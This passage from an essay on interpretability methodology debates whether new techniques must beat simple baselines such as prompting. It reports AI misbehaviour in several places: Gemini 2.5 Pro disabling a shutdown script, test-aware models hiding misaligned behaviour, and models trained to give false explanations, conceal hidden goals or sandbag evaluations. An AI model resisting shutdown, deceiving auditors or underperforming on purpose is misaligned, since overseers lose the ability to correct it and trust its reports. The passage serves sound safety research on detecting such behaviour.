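A tie is hard to publish as a "negative result" paper. NeurIPS accepts such papers, but the result must be surprising, change how people approach an important question, and come with a deeper analysis of why it happened. The evidence that sparse autoencoder probes add nothing to ordinary ones might qualify, because many researchers had expected them to help. Few people would be surprised if another steering method failed to beat a good prompt.

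TMLR's approach seems best for most cases. Failing to beat the baseline should rule out the claim of superiority, and reviewers should then judge the paper's remaining claims. If Candour takes eight points off the rate that a tuned prompt achieves, that result is worth publishing. If its inventors have only the 12% and 14% results, a selective conference could fairly reject the paper as too minor, while a journal like TMLR might accept it if readers could learn something from the experiments. If they know about the prompt and still call Candour the state of the art, reviewers at any venue should reject the paper.

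## Should a new idea have to beat today's baseline?

Research groups have to decide whether to keep working on an idea that a simple method already matches, long before a journal or conference judges the finished paper. Interpretability researchers have argued about this openly, partly because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) disappointed many of them.

### The case for starting simple

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something new only once these have failed. The team accepts complicated methods that demonstrably work, but it thinks interpretability researchers, including its own members, are too fond of fancy techniques. Each extra layer of complexity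 adds more settings to tune and more places for bugs.

The team's main example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's reasoning, it suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, because another group found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

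Method minimalism requires a way to tell whether a method has failed. Google DeepMind uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, one team can train a hidden goal into a model and another can try to discover it, as preparation for finding hidden goals in future AI systems. A proxy task is good if success on it would be evidence of progress toward the real goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

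The team demands baselines mainly from papers that propose a method. If a paper proposes an explanation of some behaviour, the team asks for a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be true.

### Discoveries without a use in view

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn warned against relying on scores too early. Comparing methods requires a score, and a young field doesn't yet know what to score. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. A physicist in the 1800s comparing theories of how the Sun produces energy would not have included nuclear physics. Researchers can also carefully measure something that doesn't track what they care about. Olah and Jermyn did this themselves when summary statistics made a change to SAE training look promising. They realized the statistics were misleading only when they later looked at the features.

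They suggest looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument, such as the cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope. They admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. For example, some methods for explaining image classifiers produce detailed pictures, but most of the detail comes from the original image. Ruling out this kind of mistake requires a comparison, such as the earlier one with partly random SAEs.

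A tool used only to suggest hypotheses still needs a baseline. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In every case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Still, anyone who claims a tool found a surprising hypothesis could easily run the same check.

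A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected more broadly that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would do for the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and wants part of the field to do it. But it expects curiosity to attract more than enough researchers anyway, and suggests that they pause after about two weeks to look for signs of progress.

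The examples of Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence than they seem. We remember them because they succeeded, so we can't use them to judge how often research without a clear use turns out to be useful. Scientists could also test their theories long before most of the practical uses appeared. Astronomers, for example, could compare Newton's predictions with the movements of the planets. The objection is a good reason not to demand a use in advance, but it doesn't justify exempting a theory from every test.

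In a 2026 response to Olah and Jermyn, Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, sympathises with free exploration but warns that a field without shared tests follows fashion. In such a field, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. A benchmark lets an outsider with a strange idea get a hearing by scoring well. Potts started out in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's 1995 "Minimalist Program" is still only a program after three decades of intense study.

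Potts also believes that most criticism of SAEs had little effect until influential insiders repeated it. Potts co-created AxBench, one of the benchmarks used to criticize SAEs, and so isn't a neutral judge of this. Potts accepts that benchmarks can keep people improving old ideas, and suggests making new benchmarks often, since AxBench took only a few months and little money to create.

### When might a tie not last?

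Alignment researchers can also argue that today's baselines may stop working on future models, a concern that doesn't apply to designing a faster equation solver. Prompting relies on the model following instructions, and training on labelled examples relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might only pretend to follow instructions, or give answers that nobody can check. A method that depends on neither condition could tie with the baseline today and do much better than it later.

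Leo Gao makes a similar case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). If researchers understand why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on very different models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. Gao compares working without that understanding to fixing software by switching settings until the fault goes away. But Gao also wants strict measurements of how well explanations account for a model's behaviour, and says every existing technique scores zero on the strongest ones available.

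Authors may argue that a new method need not beat today's baseline because the baseline will fail on future models. This argument is sound only if they name the condition they expect to stop holding, explain why their method would still work without it, and show that their method has an advantage in a setting that imitates the failure.

Candour, the hypothetical steering method from the previous section, had no clear advantage over a prompt. Its developers might say that a deceptive model would ignore the prompt. But if they found the steering direction using answers that people had labelled as sycophantic, Candour needs human judgement just as much as fine-tuning does. If they found the direction by comparing the model's activations with and without an instruction, Candour depends on how the model responds to that instruction.

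| Condition that may fail | Simple methods that rely on it | How to imitate the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model is open about its aims | Asking it, or reading its explanations | Train a model to hide a goal or explain itself falsely |
| People can judge its answers | Fine-tuning and probes that need labels | Let only a weaker model see the answers |
| It does its best when tested | Ordinary tests of ability | Train a model to underperform in tests |

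Sometimes a condition has already failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers steered it away from this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering had a specific advantage over the obvious, simpler alternative of writing more realistic tests, which was difficult because the model could recognise text written by a language model. Steering was also simple, since the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind mentions that the vector might itself have made the model misbehave, but thinks this unlikely.

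### Do simple methods still work on models that hide something?

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, came closest to testing the argument directly. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each rule depended on one to four of the facts. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some were trained to give false explanations based on irrelevant facts, and the rest were not trained to explain them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, tried to work out the rule, and predicted 90 more. The table shows the agent's accuracy with different kinds of extra information.

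| Extra information | Truthful models | Models not taught to explain | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking for an explanation worked best with truthful models, but with misleading ones it was slightly worse than having no extra information. Relevance patching, which works backwards through the model to estimate how much each fact affected the decision, helped in all three groups, so it did better than explanations when the model was misleading. The argument from future models predicts this reversal. But a method isn't necessarily useful just because it avoids relying on the model's honesty, since SAEs and circuit tracing also read the model's internals and gave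 no reliable benefit in any group.

Zhong and colleagues also prove why a tie on an honest model may reveal little about a tool. Let *D* be the decisions the agent has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from adding *W* is limited by

0 ≤ gain ≤ √[ ½ · I(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ]

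Here *I* is the information about *Y* that *W* adds to *D*, *V* and *X*. If the explanation gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool can't improve the prediction.

Relevance patching had less of an advantage over some other simple methods. A program that took a majority vote among possible rules that fitted the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the misleading models, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program knew what type of rule to look for, which an auditor of a real model would not. With only three decisions, relevance patching led the agent without extra information by about ten points on the misleading models, but the gap narrowed as the number of decisions grew. An auditor who can question a model freely might do just as well by asking more questions.

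Simple methods held up better in another experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. Most were meant to be hard to catch. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

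The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write varied passages for the model to continue outside its role as an assistant. The next two tools also used a second model to write prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than these three. They averaged 46.9% on the easiest group of models, against 40.2% for chat, but on the models with the stronger training against confession they averaged nearly four points below chat.

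Prompting can still work when a model hides something. A direct question may fail, but the same model can reveal its behaviour while continuing a document or writing the user's next message. The new method should therefore be compared with the best simple method for the changed condition, even if a different one worked before. Prompting tricks also have limits, since no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models. The agent ignored or misread some useful evidence, so a more capable one might get more from every tool.

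Fine-tuning was the simple method that still worked in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team couldn't detect them from their outputs, and prompting did not reliably restore their abilities. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Someone also has to produce the correct demonstration, so the method might not work for tasks beyond human ability.

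### How realistic are the imitations?

Results on models trained to keep secrets can change quickly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that tools that read activations helped uncover the secrets but were less successful than prompt-based methods. Two months later, *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It matched or beat the best prompt-based method on two of three tasks that involved uncovering secrets.

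This success did not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with a model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Opus did no better with activation oracles, SAEs or a third activation-reading tool than with the conversation alone. The researchers even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

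They suggest that a trained-in secret is easy to find because it often appears in the activations as a concept that is nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect the two. The models in this experiment were not hiding anything, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage with deceptive models, but it raises the possibility that earlier successes depended on how researchers planted the secrets.

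*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in several ways. The researchers tried to match how often the models showed each quirk, so that stronger behaviour would not explain the difference. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's answers, and 10.8% in models that had it mixed into their normal preference training, which is more realistic.

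These were small models with harmless quirks, but the differences are large enough that success on only one kind of test model is unconvincing. Results can also depend on the hidden trait. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used 163 models with planted biases, all three internal tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. A team that claims its method will work on deceptive models should test it on several behaviours and several ways of planting them. Ideally, people with no stake in the method would make the models.

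Some future conditions are too uncertain to imitate. For example, a model might reason in numbers that people can't read, and nobody knows exactly what such models will look like. Google DeepMind would usually wait until models advance enough to make the problem testable. Waiting is sensible for most problems, but it could be dangerous if the first model that deceives its developers is also powerful enough to cause serious harm. Researchers may then have good reason to develop a method early, as long as they present it as a bet and don't claim it will beat the baseline.

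### What strict demands cost

A new method can lose to the baseline because it is immature. Established methods have often had years of improvement, and a new tool's raw output may be hard to use at first. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of SAEs and activation oracles in several stages before their agent could use it. If everyone had stopped trying to read secrets from activations after the first tools lost to prompts, nobody would have learned that activation oracles could do better.

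Strict demands can also favour well-funded groups, depending on the baseline. Almost any team can afford to test a prompt, but beating the best published system on a large model costs much more. Potts estimates that retraining Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing power. A small team with a better design could lose only because it can't afford to train at that scale.

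Public test models reduce this problem, and both *Pando* and *AuditBench* released theirs. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about a day and about $600 searching for better interpretability methods on their models. After 78 experiments, its best method beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

Skipping an early comparison can also waste time. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and says it would have made faster progress had it measured their usefulness on proxy tasks instead of how accurately they rebuilt activations. Running a simple baseline at the start would have saved time, and SAEs wouldn't have had to beat it immediately. A research group can continue with an idea that loses such a comparison if the group has a specific reason to expect improvement and decides beforehand when to check again. Neither side rejects this. DeepMind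 wants some researchers to keep exploring, and Gao wants stricter measurements, so they disagree mostly about how many people should work on each approach.
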